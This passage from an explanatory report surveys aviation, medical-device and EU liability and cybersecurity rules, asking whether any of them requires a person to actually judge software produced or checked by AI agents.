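| DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software | The company seeking approval | Check certain work that someone else did, unless a tool can do so equally well |
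| EU Product Liability Directive | Mainly the manufacturer | Nothing |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Mainly the manufacturer | Sign a declaration of conformity for the manufacturer |

IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, sorts software into three classes, from A, where a failure can't injure anyone, to C, where it could kill or seriously injure someone. Higher classes need more checks and documents. The standard excludes validation and the final release of the device, so it doesn't settle who makes the acceptance decision. The clearest example of a requirement for a named approver is in ISO 13485, which US device regulations have incorporated since February 2, 2026. The manufacturer has to record who authorised a product's release, but that person doesn't need to have examined the code.

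The US Food and Drug Administration's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) is nonbinding guidance on the software, including AI tools, that manufacturers use in production and quality management. It doesn't cover the software inside a device. It leaves the choice of checks to the manufacturer and recommends more evidence where a failure could endanger patients. It also recommends that the record of those checks include a conclusion that the software is acceptable for its intended use. In the sample record, one person tests a spreadsheet and nobody else signs.

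Another example in the guidance involves a program that orders and delivers materials to a production line. If a qualified person checks the materials before use, the manufacturer can rate the risk as intermediate, because that person should catch a wrong delivery. If the program does this check instead, the risk is high and the manufacturer needs stronger evidence that the program works. FDA doesn't forbid the fully automated version. The person is there to catch errors, so this reason for using a person would weaken if a machine proved better at catching them.

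DO-178C, published in 2011, is the usual way to show regulators that aircraft software is safe. It has five levels, based on how bad a failure could be. At level A, the highest, the company has to meet 71 objectives, 30 of them "with independence". At level D, it has to meet 26 objectives, 2 of them with independence. For verification, independence means that someone other than the developer does the checking.

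The standard's definition also allows a tool to do the equivalent of a human check. But a team that wants to rely on a tool's output without checking it generally has to qualify the tool first, which means providing evidence that it does that job dependably. This would be difficult for a language model that can give different answers to the same question.

DO-178C comes closer than the other rules to requiring a person to actually judge the software, but it dates from a time when people wrote the code. If an engineer asks an agent for some code, it isn't obvious which of them is the developer. If the engineer counts as the developer, somebody else has to verify the code. If only the agent counts, the engineer could verify the code alone and repeat any misunderstanding of the requirement they had when they asked for it.

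**Liability in the EU.** The new Product Liability Directive, *Liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), makes manufacturers liable for defective software even if they weren't at fault. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, also titled *Liability for defective products*. If a defective program that controls a heater sets fire to someone's kitchen, the manufacturer has to pay, whether a person, an AI or nobody approved the program.

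Careful human approval isn't one of the defences listed in the directive. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That will probably be harder to prove if an AI tool on the market would have found the defect. The directive may therefore encourage manufacturers to add AI checks, even though it doesn't require them.

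Courts can also order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume the product was defective if the manufacturer does not. A company therefore has good reason to keep records of its checks, whether people or AI did them.

The directive wouldn't help the shop recover its $2,400. It covers injuries, property damage and data loss, but not purely financial losses or damage to property used only for work. It also judges a product by the safety the public is entitled to expect, not by its fitness for use, so a program can fail validation without being defective under the directive. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), companies that sell AI agents under their own brand will likewise be liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. People who lose money have to rely on their contract or on other laws.

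The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules in October, while the centre-right argued that Europe already had enough regulation. The dispute is over who should pay for harm, so even a new liability law might not require a person to approve software.

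The Cyber Resilience Act covers digital products sold in the EU, including software. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) explains that manufacturers have had to report serious incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 11, 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. The main obligations start on December 11, 2027. The act also requires importers to check that the manufacturer has carried out the required assessment and drawn up the declaration of conformity, according to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

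A named person signs the full form of that declaration on the manufacturer's behalf. The form, which the legal website Springlex (2024) reproduces, has spaces for that person's name, function and signature. The short version in Springlex's *Simplified EU Declaration of Conformity* (2024) names only the manufacturer.

The signer declares that the product complies with EU law, which is different from judging whether it does what its users want. The form has no space for what the signer tested or understood. If a company wants the signature to mean that somebody judged the program, it has to add that requirement itself.
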